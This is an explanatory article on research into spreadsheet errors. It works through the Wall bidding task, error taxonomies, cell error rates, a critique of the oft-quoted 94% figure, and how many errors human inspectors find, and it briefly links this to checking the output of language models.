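# Spreadsheet errors, unchecked trust in familiar tools, and the checking of AI output

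## What a spreadsheet error is and how it is studied

A spreadsheet is a computer document made up of a grid of cells, each of which can hold a number, text or a formula that computes a value from other cells. Programs such as Microsoft Excel let people with no training in programming build budgets, forecasts and price calculations, and firms and governments base decisions on the results. Since the 1980s researchers have studied how often those results are wrong, how many of the errors people find when they check, and how often they check. Their findings are now also relevant to large language models, AI systems trained on text that produce text, code or files on request, because people must either check that output or take it on trust.

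### The Wall task

The field's best-known test problem, the Wall task, first appeared in Raymond Panko's *Hitting the Wall* (1996). Panko, a business professor at the University of Hawaii, wanted to answer the objection that people in earlier experiments might have made so many errors only because the problems were hard or required accounting they did not know. The Wall task requires little beyond multiplication. Panko and Ralph Sprague used it again in a 1998 study, and *Experimenting with ChatGPT for Spreadsheet Formula Generation* (2023) uses it as a benchmark to test a language model.

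The problem is to prepare two bids for a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick, one using lava rock at $3 per cubic foot and the other using brick at $2. A crew of two needs three eight-hour days to build either wall. Each worker earns $10 an hour, benefits add 20% to wages, and each bid is the expected cost plus 30% profit.

Labour comes to 2 people × 3 days × 8 hours × $10, or $480, and benefits raise that to $576. The wall has a volume of 240 cubic feet, so the lava rock costs $720 and the brick $480. Adding labour gives total costs of $1,296 and $1,056, and with the profit the bids are $1,684.80 for lava rock and $1,372.80 for brick. Here is one way to set this out as a spreadsheet:

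| Row | A | B | C | Value shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crew size | 2 | | |
| 2 | Days | 3 | | |
| 3 | Hours per day | 8 | | |
| 4 | Hourly wage | 10 | | |
| 5 | Benefits rate | 20% | | |
| 6 | Labour cost | `=B1*B2*B3*B4*(1+B5)` | | 576 |
| 7 | Length | 20 | | |
| 8 | Height | 6 | | |
| 9 | Thickness | 2 | | |
| 10 | Volume | `=B7*B8*B9` | | 240 |
| 11 | Profit rate | 30% | | |
| 12 | Material | Brick | Lava rock | |
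| 13 | Price per cubic foot | 2 | 3 | |
| 14 | Materials cost | `=B13*$B$10` | `=C13*$B$10` | 480 and 720 |
| 15 | Total cost | `=B14+$B$6` | `=C14+$B$6` | 1,056 and 1,296 |
| 16 | Bid | `=B15*(1+$B$11)` | `=C15*(1+$B$11)` | 1,372.80 and 1,684.80 |

A formula begins with an equals sign and refers to other cells by column letter and row number. Changing the 20 in B7 to 30 updates the volume and both bids at once. People rarely type every formula from scratch. They write the one for brick in column B and copy it into column C, and the program shifts each reference one column to the right, so that B13 becomes C13. A dollar sign stops the shift, which matters here because the volume is only in B10. Without the dollar signs, the copy in C14 would multiply the price of lava rock by the empty cell C10, which Excel treats as zero. The rock would then cost nothing, and the bid would drop to $748.80,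 so far below the bid for the cheaper material that a glance at the two would raise suspicion.

If the builder forgets that the crew has two people, labour falls to $288 with benefits and the lava rock bid falls to $1,310.40. That number doesn't look odd, and the lava rock bid is still $312 higher than the brick bid. But a contractor who wins the lava rock job at that price will spend $1,296 on it and keep $14.40, and one who wins the brick job at $998.40 will lose money. Of the 30 errors Panko's 72 students made, 11 were this one.

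### Kinds of error

Forgetting the crew is an omission error because the model lacks something it needs. The term is part of a scheme that Panko and Richard Halverson published in 1996. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) restates and revises the scheme. A mechanical error is a simple slip, such as typing 200 instead of 20 or pointing to the price of brick in the formula for lava rock. A logic error is a wrong method, or a formula that expresses the right method incorrectly. An example is adding the 20% for benefits to the cost of the rock as well as to the wages.

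Any of these slips makes a bid wrong straight away, so all of them are quantitative errors. They are also bottom-line errors, since the bids are the results that the spreadsheet exists to produce. A qualitative error leaves the current numbers right but makes later ones more likely to be wrong. For example, the builder might type 10 into the labour formula instead of referring to B4. Both bids would be correct at first. But if wages rose to $12 and a colleague changed B4, neither bid would change, and the lava rock bid would stay at $1,684.80 when it should be $1,834.56. Panko reports that Teo and Tan, in a 1997 experiment, found that students who had buried numbers in formulas like this made more errors when they later changed the assumptions.

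The mix of error types depends heavily on the task. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that omissions made up 53% of the errors in the 1998 Wall study and mechanical errors 3%. In an experiment with a different task, omissions made up 31% and mechanical errors 23%. Panko attributes the high share of omissions in the Wall study to the wording of the task, which packs crew size, days and hours into two short sentences and overloads the reader's memory. That share may therefore be partly an artefact of the word problem, and it is no guide to offices, where the person building the spreadsheet often has no written list of what to include.

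Researchers have not agreed on how to classify spreadsheet errors. Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson of the Tuck School of Business at Dartmouth College reviewed the proposed schemes in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (2008). They found schemes that sorted errors by cause, by form or by the stage at which they arose. The most elaborate scheme mixed these, so one error could fit two categories. Researchers also use the same terms differently. For Panko and Halverson, an omission is something in the requirements that never reached the spreadsheet. In the Tuck group's scheme, as Panko points out, it is a formula that points to a blank cell. By the Tuck definition, the missing dollar signs in C14 produce an omission, but the forgotten worker is not one. A number inside a formula is not always an error either. Powell and colleagues give the example of a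 formula that multiplies last year's sales by one plus the growth rate, and the `(1+B5)` in the table is just as harmless.

Raters can agree well when they know the correct answer. Panko and Halverson, marking student spreadsheets separately, found the same 209 quantitative errors and at first disagreed about the type of only one, made by three students who had added expenses to revenues instead of subtracting them. One rater called this a logic error and the other a mechanical one. An auditor who has only the finished file faces that difficulty all the time, because different causes can produce the same formula. Someone who writes `=C13*C10` may have forgotten the dollar signs or may never have learned what they do. The missing worker is harder still, because a labour formula without a crew size would be correct for a one-person job.

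Irons (2008), in *The Wall and The Ball*, describes a real finance textbook model that calculates tax by multiplying profit by the tax rate. This works until the forecast shows a loss, when the tax becomes a receipt. The writer may not have known the accounting rule, may have forgotten that profits can be negative, or may have thought a shortcut good enough for a demonstration. Irons considers all three explanations, and the formulas are consistent with each. The error is also hard to classify as qualitative or quantitative, because it does no harm while the firm is profitable but gives a wrong number in the first year with a loss.

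For this reason, Powell and colleagues advise auditors to classify what they can see and leave the study of causes to laboratory experiments. Their own audit categories only partly follow this advice, because they include both descriptions of a formula, such as "refers to the wrong cell", and guesses about how it got there, such as "misuse of copy and paste".

### Three kinds of study

Much of the evidence comes from a small community. Panko has run experiments in Hawaii since the 1990s and regards spreadsheet errors as ordinary human error, like mistakes in typing or programming. The Tuck group has mostly studied operational spreadsheets, which are finished and in use in an organisation, and is warier of general figures. The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG) holds conferences for researchers, consultants and practitioners. It also collects news stories about spreadsheets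 that went badly wrong, as a long-time member explained in an article for the Society of Actuaries.

In a development experiment, participants build a spreadsheet from a word problem. In the original Wall study, students took the task home in a sealed envelope and had 45 minutes to complete it. Panko compared their bids with a model solution and corrected the errors in each wrong bid until it matched. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, claims that such experiments allow complete error detection, at least for errors that change the bottom line, because the researcher knows the answer. No other design allows this. Errors can still be hard to count. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, gave up counting them and scored each spreadsheet as right or wrong, partly because three students had submitted work that did not resemble an income statement.

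The usual measure from these experiments is the cell error rate, the share of cells that contain an error. The rate depends on which cells the researcher counts. Panko used the 25 cells of the model solution as the denominator, rather than the number of cells students had filled. Irons, who repeated the Wall task with eleven volunteers, got 1.67% on the conventional count and 6.9% after including text cells and marking down poor readability. Irons had good reason to include text, having swapped two column headings while preparing the solution to a companion problem. Every number was right, but a reader would have matched each to the wrong alternative.

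Development experiments cannot establish how wrong office spreadsheets are. Powell and colleagues note that operational spreadsheets are typically large, built by a team over a long period and used repeatedly, while laboratory spreadsheets are small and built by one person in a short time. Operational spreadsheets could contain more errors because they have more cells, or fewer because repeated use gives people more chances to notice mistakes. Panko also argues in *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research* that researchers keep reusing a few tasks, that they need to look beyond student samples, and that the Wall task is so easy that it yields few errors to analyse.

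In an inspection experiment, the researcher gives participants a finished spreadsheet containing known errors, usually planted, and counts how many they find by reading it cell by cell. Because the total is known, the researcher can compute a true detection rate. But planted errors reflect the researcher's idea of what people get wrong, and Panko recommends using spreadsheets in which earlier participants made their own mistakes. Most participants also get no training in how to search. They all know they are supposed to look for errors, so the results cannot show what people do when nobody has asked them to look.

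Field audits examine operational spreadsheets, whose errors are not known in advance. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes an eleven-step procedure tested on more than 100 spreadsheets from companies, a bank, a state agency and the web. Two programs first map the formulas and flag suspicious cells. The auditor follows up the flags, reads every remaining formula, and then varies the inputs to see how the results change. The auditors were students or recent graduates with about ten hours of training, and they could not question the people who had built the files. In the wall spreadsheet, they would probably catch a formula that points to an empty cell, but they could not discover the missing worker unless a note in the file mentioned a crew of two.

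An audit therefore counts only the errors that the auditors found, so the true number is at least that high if their judgements are sound. Panko argues that most audits are too light by the standards of software inspection, because a single inspector checks a whole spreadsheet without first hearing how it is meant to work. Panko recommends that several inspectors examine the same file independently, because the overlap between their lists allows an estimate of how many errors they missed. Suppose one inspector finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second inspector found half of the first one's errors, which suggests a detection rate of about a half and a total of about 30 errors. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if some errors, most likely omissions, are hard for everyone to find.

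Researchers disagree about how far the study designs make up for one another's weaknesses. Panko (2008) argues in *Thinking is Bad* that when surveys, experiments, audits and research on programming all give similar results, those results deserve confidence. Powell and colleagues agree that no study has found operational spreadsheets to be free of error, but they reject any precise figure because the studies define errors differently and look for them in different ways. Both can be right, because agreement among imperfect methods is decent evidence of roughly how common errors are, but not of an exact percentage.

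### Error rate, checking rate and detection rate

Discussions of spreadsheet risk can easily confuse three rates that need separate evidence. The error rate is how often the output is wrong, and development experiments and field audits provide evidence about it. The detection rate is the share of existing errors that a check finds, and inspection experiments measure it. The checking rate is the share of outputs that anyone checks. None of these three kinds of study is designed to measure the checking rate, so the evidence for it comes largely from surveys and interviews in which people describe their own habits.

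A little arithmetic shows how they combine. Let *e* be the share of spreadsheets that are wrong, *c* the checking rate and *d* the detection rate. If each wrong spreadsheet has one error, and people choose what to check without regard to whether it is wrong and correct whatever they find, then the share still wrong afterwards is

*e* × (1 − *c* × *d*).

If 40 of 100 spreadsheets are wrong and people check a quarter of the 100 with a method that finds half the errors, 35 wrong ones remain. A method that finds 80% of errors would still leave 32, whereas using the weaker method on every spreadsheet would leave 20. In practice people may well choose what to check by how it looks, in which case they would recheck the $748.80 bid but send the $1,310.40 bid to the customer without checking it.

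## How often spreadsheets are wrong

The checking arithmetic above needs a value for *e*, the share of spreadsheets that are wrong. Researchers can measure how often people make a mistake in a single cell and calculate how likely a spreadsheet of a given size is to contain one, or auditors can open finished spreadsheets and count how many have errors. Both methods point to a large share, but how large depends heavily on what the auditors call an error.

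### Errors per action

People get small mental tasks wrong at a fairly steady rate. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko calls the long-run number of errors per 100 actions the base error rate. It is usually between 1% and 5% for simple but nontrivial actions, such as doing a calculation or writing one line of a program. Purely mechanical actions go wrong less often. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko puts the rate for typing at 0.2% to 0.5%.

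Much of the evidence comes from software companies, because many inspect code line by line and record what they find. Panko lists four collections covering around 10,000 inspections. Weller counted 1.9 errors per 100 lines in more than 6,000 inspections, and O'Neill counted 2.0 in a national survey of software quality. Cohen found 3.2 in 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems, and Graden and Horsley found 3.7 per 100 lines across 2.5 million lines at AT&T. For spreadsheets, Panko reports an average error rate of 3.9% of cells across 14 laboratory development studies. The 967 participants worked alone on various tasks.

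The similarity between the code and spreadsheet error rates is somewhat misleading, because the code figures include only the errors inspectors found, whereas the spreadsheet figure comes from tasks to which the researcher knew the answer. The spreadsheet figure is also an average of widely varying results. Powell and colleagues, reviewing an earlier version of Panko's list, give cell error rates from 2% to 17% for eleven development experiments. In one of those, people working alone made errors in 4.6% of cells, and groups of three made errors in 1.0% on the same task. Three other experiments recorded errors as people typed their formulas and found rates of 11.3% to 21%, but people correct many such errors immediately, so these rates have little bearing on finished spreadsheets.

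Working conditions also affect the error rate. Panko cites multipliers that Swain and Guttman published in 1983. On a task that requires diagnosis and decisions, moderately high stress multiplies an experienced worker's error rate by five and a novice's by ten. Very low stress doubles the error rate. Experience hardly lowers error rates after about six months on a task.

### From cells to whole spreadsheets

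A rate of 1% or 2% per cell sounds tolerable, but a spreadsheet gives its builder many chances to go wrong. Let *e* now stand for the chance of an error in one cell, and *E* for the chance that the spreadsheet contains at least one. A single cell is right with probability 1 − *e*. If errors strike cells independently, all *N* cells are right with probability (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so

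*E* = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

If each cell has a 1% chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 25 cells, the size of the model solution to the Wall task, has a 22% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^25). With 100 cells, the chance rises to 63%. Cutting the cell error rate to 0.1% lowers the chance for 100 cells to 9.5%.

| Cells | *e* = 0.1% | *e* = 1% | *e* = 2% | *e* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
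| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 18% | 40% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 22% | 40% | 72% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 87% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

According to Panko, many people given a 5% error rate per formula guess that the whole spreadsheet has a 15% or 20% chance of containing an error. With ten formulas, the chance is 40%. The formula for this chance is easy to write incorrectly. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko printed it with a plus sign instead of the second minus sign, which would make the chance of an error in the 25-cell spreadsheet minus 28%. *Thinking is Bad* gives the chance of an error as *C*^*N*, which is the chance of having no errors if *C* is the accuracy per formula. The percentages in both papers are sensible, so the mistakes are in the typing, not the calculation.

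The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. When someone writes a formula for January and copies it across to December, all twelve cells are wrong if the original is wrong, and all are right if it is right and the references shift as they should. There was only one chance to go wrong, so setting *N* to twelve overstates the risk. *Correctness is not enough* (2008), a paper by the spreadsheet reviewer Louise Pryor, therefore sets *N* to the number of unique formulas, meaning those that are not copies of another. Spreadsheets Pryor had recently reviewed contained between 3,000 and 150,000 formula cells, but only 35 to 350 unique formulas.

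The choice between counting all formulas and counting only unique ones can matter more than the error rate. In the 50 operational spreadsheets that Powell and colleagues audited, the median number of formulas was 1,294. The median number of unique formulas was 105 according to one program and 193 according to another, because the two programs recognise copying differently. At an error rate of 0.1%, the compounding formula gives a 73% chance of at least one error for 1,294 cells, 18% for 193 and 10% for 105. Counting only unique formulas slightly understates the chance of an error, since copying can introduce errors, as it did with the missing dollar signs in the wall spreadsheet.

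Errors also cluster because a builder who misunderstands, for example, a tax rule may get every formula that uses it wrong. For a given average error rate per cell, clustering leaves more spreadsheets with no errors. *Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models* (2008) adds that *e* should be higher for complicated cells than for simple ones. It also sets *N* to the number of cells in the chain leading to a particular result, which is the right count for a bottom-line error because a mistake outside the chain cannot affect the result.

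Even with these corrections, many office spreadsheets are big enough to be at risk. The best evidence on size comes from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, because the legal proceedings that followed made its files available to researchers. Panko cites a 2015 analysis by Hermans and Murphy-Hill, who found 9,120 Enron spreadsheets with formulas, containing 20,277,835 formula cells, or about 2,200 per spreadsheet. In 2011, McDaid and colleagues found 65,806 spreadsheets on the department servers of two organisations, with an average of more than 4,000 formulas each. A program can count formulas but cannot establish how many are wrong, because the program has no information about what the builder of a file meant to calculate.

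Managers make decisions from charts and pivot tables, which summarise rows of data, as well as from formulas. A cell error rate doesn't count mistakes such as a chart that plots the wrong column. Jansen and Hermans (2018), in *The use of Charts, Pivot Tables, and Array Formulas*, searched the Enron files and another research collection, EUSES, for features that most error research overlooks.

### The 94% figure

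The most quoted number in the field is that 94% of spreadsheets contain errors. It is Panko's average over seven field audits covering 88 spreadsheets. The accounting firms Coopers and Lybrand and KPMG supplied 45 of them. Another 30 came from the consultancy Mercer, whose audits Lawrence and Lee described. The other audits were by Hicks, at the telephone company NYNEX; by Lukasik; by Butler, for the British tax authority; and by Clermont, who was testing auditing software at an industrial firm. Rittweger and Langan (2010), in *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations*, reproduce the list with notes on what several of the audits counted:

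| Audit | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | Cell error rate | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coopers and Lybrand | 23 | 91% | none given | Results off by at least 5% |
| KPMG | 22 | 91% | none given | Major errors only |
| Hicks | 1 | 100% | 1.2% | Errors found by a team of three, cell by cell |
| Lukasik | 2 | 100% | 2.2% | Errors found by rebuilding the model in another program |
| Butler | 7 | 86% | 0.4% | Errors large enough to require more tax |
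| Clermont | 3 | 100% | 3.0% | Wrong numbers and risky practices, per non-empty cell |
| Lawrence and Lee | 30 | 100% | 6.9% | "Issues" raised at first review, per unique formula |

That comes to 83 spreadsheets out of 88, or 94%. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko leaves out Clermont's three spreadsheets and gets 80 out of 85, which is also 94%.

Panko also left out older audits, on the grounds that methods improved after 1995, which raised the figure a great deal. In 2000 Panko had reported errors in 24% of the 367 spreadsheets in all field audits, but in at least 86% of those in the most recent audits. The choice is defensible. Cragg and King, who found errors in 5 of 20 spreadsheets, had a single auditor spend about two hours on each. An earlier audit by Butler found errors in 10.7% of 273 tax returns, but it counted only errors that required an additional payment.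 But the seven remaining audits are not a random sample. Lawrence and Lee's 30 spreadsheets, for example, were the most financially significant ones that Mercer had audited in a year. Louise Pryor points out that this kind of selection could push the figure either way, since a firm may send its auditors the spreadsheets it suspects or the ones it has taken most care over.

Powell and colleagues examined the seven sources and found that three were unpublished and most gave little or no information about what counted as an error or how errors were found. The strongest objection is to the average cell error rate of 5.2%, which is often quoted with the 94%. Of the 43 spreadsheets behind that average, 30 came from Lawrence and Lee, who never reported a cell error rate. They reported that when auditors first saw a model, they raised issues with the developer about 6.9% of unique formulas. Lawrence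 and Lee did not define an issue, and developers then revised the models six times on average before finishing them.

Without Lawrence and Lee, the average cell error rate of the other 13 spreadsheets is 1.3%, a quarter of the published 5.2%. The share of spreadsheets with at least one error falls only from 94% to 91% (53 of the remaining 58). The 5.2% average therefore has very little support. The 94% is better supported than the critique might suggest, as long as "error" can mean anything from a serious misstatement to a risky habit.

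The error rate depends on what counts as an error, as Clermont's audit illustrates. *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008) gives 1,832 errors in 78 worksheets, or 3.03% of the non-empty cells. Powell and colleagues note that only 241 of these were quantitative errors, or 0.4% of the non-empty cells. The rate also varied from 0.08% in one workbook to 6.7% in another.

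People who repeat the figure tend to drop these details. Rittweger and Langan date Panko's summary to 1998, although three of the seven audits are later. *How to review a spreadsheet*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), calls it "a common statistic" that as many as 90% of spreadsheets contain a mistake. Summaries of Panko's 2000 paper also disagree. *Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models* cites it as saying that 20% to 60% of spreadsheets contain a serious error, while *Correctness is not enough* cites it as saying that 80% to 90% contain significant errors.

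The number returned to the news in 2024, when the science site Phys.org published *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024). The article, supplied by an academic publisher, presents the percentage as the finding of "a recent study". That study, *Spreadsheet quality assurance* by Poon, Lau and colleagues (2024), is a review of 35.5 years of journal articles and 10.5 years of conference papers, not an audit of new spreadsheets. The percentage is the same as Panko's, and the newest audit on his list dates from 2004. The word "critical" in the headline is also hard to justify, since Panko's total includes Clermont's risky practices and Mercer's queries about unfinished drafts.

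### The Tuck group's first audit

The Tuck group criticised other people's error counts, then published its own and explained its method. Powell and colleagues applied their protocol to 50 operational spreadsheets and found 483 separate errors, counting a copied error only once. Each error affected about ten cells on average, so 4,855 of the 270,722 formulas, or 1.79%, were wrong or risky. Of the 50 spreadsheets, 47 had at least one error. That is 94%, the same figure the group had questioned earlier.

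Hard-coding, or typing numbers into formulas, was the largest category, with 182 of the 483 errors and 2,111 of the affected cells. It is usually a qualitative error, and leaving it out lowers the cell error rate to about 1.0%. In a later paper, the group gives a range of 0.8% to 1.8%, depending on how an error is defined. The average is also a poor description of any one spreadsheet. Among the 47 with errors, the median had 41 affected cells, while one had 1,711, more than a third of the total.

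These figures are probably too low. An audit took 3.25 hours on average, including recording the results. The average spreadsheet had about 5,400 formulas, so the auditors covered about 28 a minute, although most were copies. Panko's complaint that most audits are too light applies here, since the 85 spreadsheets in Panko's own table took several days each to audit. The Tuck auditors also could not ask the people who built the spreadsheets, so they accepted a suspicious formula when they could not be sure it was wrong. If they found about half of the errors, roughly what individual inspectors find in experiments, the true rate would be between 1.6% and 3.6%. That is well within the range Panko expects from research on human error, but below 5.2%.

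### The second audit and the size of errors

The number of errors in a spreadsheet doesn't show whether they matter, so Powell, Lawson and Baker measured their effect in a second audit, reported in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2007). They recruited 25 volunteers from two consulting companies, a financial firm, a manufacturer and a college. Each volunteer supplied a spreadsheet they had built and understood well. Two researchers audited every file independently, combined their lists of issues and went through each issue with the builder. The researchers then corrected the confirmed errors one by one and recorded how much an important result changed.

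The researchers raised 381 issues, and 117 turned out to be errors. The rest were poor practices or correct formulas that had looked wrong. Since fewer than a third of the issues were errors, Lawrence and Lee's 6.9% is hard to read as an error rate. If the same proportion of Mercer's issues had been real errors, the rate would have been about 2%. This conversion is rough because Mercer's auditors were looking at drafts, and because builders asked to confirm a mistake have some reason to deny it.

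Of the 117 errors, 70 affected at least one number and 47 affected none. (The paper misprints 117 as 177 in one place. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (Croll, 2008) repeats the misprint and also changes 70 to 79, directly above a table with the correct totals.) Many of the 47 were formulas that pointed to a wrong cell that happened to hold the same value as the right one. For example, if lava rock and brick both cost $2 per cubic foot, a lava rock formula that used the price of brick would produce the right bid until one of the prices changed.

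Most of the errors that changed a result had a small effect. Powell and colleagues could calculate a percentage change for 66 of these 70 errors, and the change was under 10% for 47 of them. But it exceeded 100% for four, and the largest error in money terms changed a result by more than $110 million.

Quality varied widely between and within organisations. Two spreadsheets from one organisation accounted for 66 of the 117 errors, while two others from the same organisation had none. All five from one small consulting company were free of errors. Croll, who chaired EuSpRIG, calculated that if a quarter of all spreadsheets are error-free, five in a row would occur by chance about one time in a thousand, and concluded that the firm must have had a process for removing errors. That may well be true, but the calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Croll picked out the best of five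 organisations after seeing the results, and five files from one small firm are not independent of one another.

More worryingly, people did not seem to take more care when the stakes were higher. Powell and colleagues describe a staff rota for a medical practice as nearly perfect, although a mistake in it would have done little damage. The financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating tax liabilities in the billions were hard to understand and prone to error. The group did not measure risk, so this was an impression.

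The group concludes that many errors are benign. Their suggested explanation is that builders watch the results they care about and fix errors there, so the errors left for an auditor to find are mostly in places nobody uses. This is plausible, but it covers only errors that are visible in the file. The group concedes in the same paper that an audit cannot detect a badly formulated problem, and that such errors "may be the most consequential". The missing worker in the wall spreadsheet is one such error.

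Other audits give thin and contradictory evidence on how much errors matter. Coopers and Lybrand found that 91% of the spreadsheets they audited gave results off by at least 5%. But Powell and colleagues report that experienced consultants who audit spreadsheets told Panko in 2003 that about 5% had serious errors. Hicks's team found 45 errors in one spreadsheet that together put the results off by only 1.2%, but Rittweger and Langan note that one omission in the same spreadsheet could have caused an error of more than $1 billion. Clermont found no wrong results that might have seriously harmed the company.

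How large an error must be to count as serious depends on what the spreadsheet is used for. Panko observes that a small error can be very damaging in an annual budget, whereas in the purchase of another company an error would have to be large to stand out from the uncertainty in the estimates. A percentage alone is therefore not enough to judge whether an error mattered, and none of these audits traced wrong numbers to the decisions based on them.

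### What range the evidence supports

In the audits that report a usable rate, between 0.4% (Butler) and 3.0% (Clermont) of formula cells in finished spreadsheets had errors. The Tuck group found 0.8% to 1.8%. Allowing for errors that the auditors missed, a reasonable estimate is 1% to 4% if risky practices count as errors, and closer to 1% if only wrong numbers do. Butler's figure and Clermont's rate of quantitative errors suggest that the rate of wrong numbers alone could be below 1%.

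For whole spreadsheets, the second Tuck audit is the most useful source because the builders confirmed the errors and the researchers measured the effects. Its results by workbook show how quickly the share falls as the definition tightens:

| What makes a spreadsheet wrong | Number out of 25 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed error | 16 | 64% |
| An error that changes a number | 11 | 44% |
| An error that changes a number by at least 10% | 8 | 32% |
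| An error that changes a number by more than 100% | 4 | 16% |

The sample is small, and the volunteers chose which files to submit. Even in a random sample, 11 out of 25 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. The true share could be higher than 44% if the auditors missed errors. But the share of spreadsheets with a bottom-line error could be lower, because some errors may have changed only numbers that nobody relied on.

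A fair estimate is that a third to two thirds of operational spreadsheets of the size these auditors examined currently contain at least one wrong number. The 40 in 100 assumed in the earlier example falls within that range. A figure above 90% is right only for the much broader claim that a careful outsider will find something in the file that ought to be fixed.

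## How many errors people find when they look

People who read through a small spreadsheet looking for errors usually find between half and two thirds of them. This share is the detection rate, *d* in the checking arithmetic above. Panko puts the average at 60% across nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. Some kinds of error are much harder to find than that average suggests, and a second or third reader helps less than one might expect.

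### Experiments with planted errors

Dennis Galletta and colleagues ran two early experiments. In the first, from 1993, 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students searched six simple spreadsheets for planted errors and found 56% of them, as Panko reports in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007). The accountants found slightly more than the students. People with more spreadsheet experience worked faster than beginners but found no more errors.

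In the second experiment, reported in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996), Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues gave 113 MBA students a one-page spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Some students worked on paper and others on a screen, and in each group only some could see the formulas. Overall, the students found about half of the errors. Those using paper found more than those using a screen but took longer. Students who could see the formulas did no better than the rest. Printing each formula in small type under its value did not help either, although it seemed to reduce the number of correct cells marked as wrong.

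Oddly, the formulas made no difference, possibly because a reader can redo the sums on a single page. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 240 cubic feet of lava rock at $3 costs $720 without seeing the formula in C14. Nobody can do that for a file with thousands of formulas, so the finding may not apply to large spreadsheets.

Howe and Simkin's participants did better in 2006, finding 67% of the planted errors. Powell and colleagues report that Howe and Simkin could not identify personal characteristics that explained who found more. Howe and Simkin's one general result was that formula errors were harder to find than other errors.

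Studies conflict on whether experienced users find more errors. In an online survey by Purser and Chadwick, experienced users found a much higher percentage of errors than novices. After learning a classification of error types, the participants found more qualitative errors but fewer quantitative ones. But in Anderson (2004), 65 people who had used spreadsheets for 6.8 years on average found only 37% of 15 planted errors, the lowest detection rate in this group of studies.

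### Easy and hard errors

Anderson also ran 11 auditing programs on the same spreadsheet. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, reproduce the results for every error. Here are nine of the 15:

| Planted error | Found by people | Found by software |
|---|---|---|
| A variable left out | 58% | 18% |
| Operations in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
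| 25 typed instead of C25 | 55% | 36% |
| Wrong cell added | 42% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Values summed that should not be | 17% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Faulty VLOOKUP (a function that looks up a value in a table) | 6% | 9% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |

Each error in the experiment was found by fewer than 60% of the participants, and nobody found all of them. People were worst at finding errors they could not see without knowing how Excel works. For example, a cell that holds "720" as text looks just like one that holds the number 720, but Excel's SUM function skips the text.

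The top row is surprising because researchers generally regard omissions as the hardest errors to find. The likely explanation is that "omission" again covers two kinds of error. In one, a formula leaves out a variable that appears elsewhere in the sheet, so a reader can see an input that nothing uses. In the other, something the model needs is missing from the file altogether. Aurigemma and Panko point out that Anderson planted few errors of the second kind.

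If the builder of the wall spreadsheet forgets the crew size, a reader can check and approve every formula without finding the error. To find it, the reader must ask what labour costs depend on, because nothing in the sheet shows that the crew size is missing. Panko cites a 1984 study by Allwood of people solving statistics problems. They seldom made omission errors, but they caught so few of them that omissions made up a disproportionate share of the errors that remained at the end.

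Practice may help people find errors. In an experiment reported in *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection* (Teo and Lee-Partridge, 2001), practice improved students' detection of logic errors and omissions more than of mechanical errors, which were the easiest of the three to find. Qualitative errors were much harder to find than any of these, understandably, since they leave the numbers right.

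Checking one's own work appears to be harder still. In the original Wall study, Panko gave 19 students back their own incorrect spreadsheets after 20 minutes of instruction on how to look for errors. The students did not know whether their bids were wrong. Only three of the 19 (16%) found and corrected their errors. Panko suspected that the thinking that leads a person to make an error also keeps them from seeing it. Omissions, which a stranger might have missed too, made up 17 of the 30 errors in the study, but they do not fully explain the result. If the 19 spreadsheets had the same mix of errors as the full set, about eight had only logic errors, and finding every logic error would have fixed about eight files rather than three.

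### Why three inspectors find less than expected

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then inspected it again in 20 groups of three, and the groups found 83%. No group found an error that all its members had missed when working alone, so the meetings only combined what members had already found. One group left out an error that a member had found earlier.

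Each inspector missed an error with probability 0.37, so if the three inspectors in a group were independent, all three would miss it with probability 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%. The groups missed 17%, more than three times as many. The lost error explains little of this gap, because it was one of 160 chances to find an error (20 groups times eight errors). Differences in skill don't explain the gap either if Panko formed the groups at random, since a weak inspector is then no more likely than anyone else to be grouped with other weak ones.

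The explanation is that some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose each inspector has a 95% chance of finding each of four easy errors and a 31% chance of finding each of four hard ones, which still averages 63%. A group of three would then find almost all the easy errors but only 67% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 84%, very close to what Panko measured. The 95% and 31% are invented, but Panko did report that certain types of error were especially hard to detect and that groups helped most with those.

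With the same invented numbers, two inspectors would each find about five errors and have four in common. The overlap method described earlier would give an estimate of 6.4 errors, when the true total is eight. Someone using that estimate to decide whether a spreadsheet needs another reading would stop too soon.

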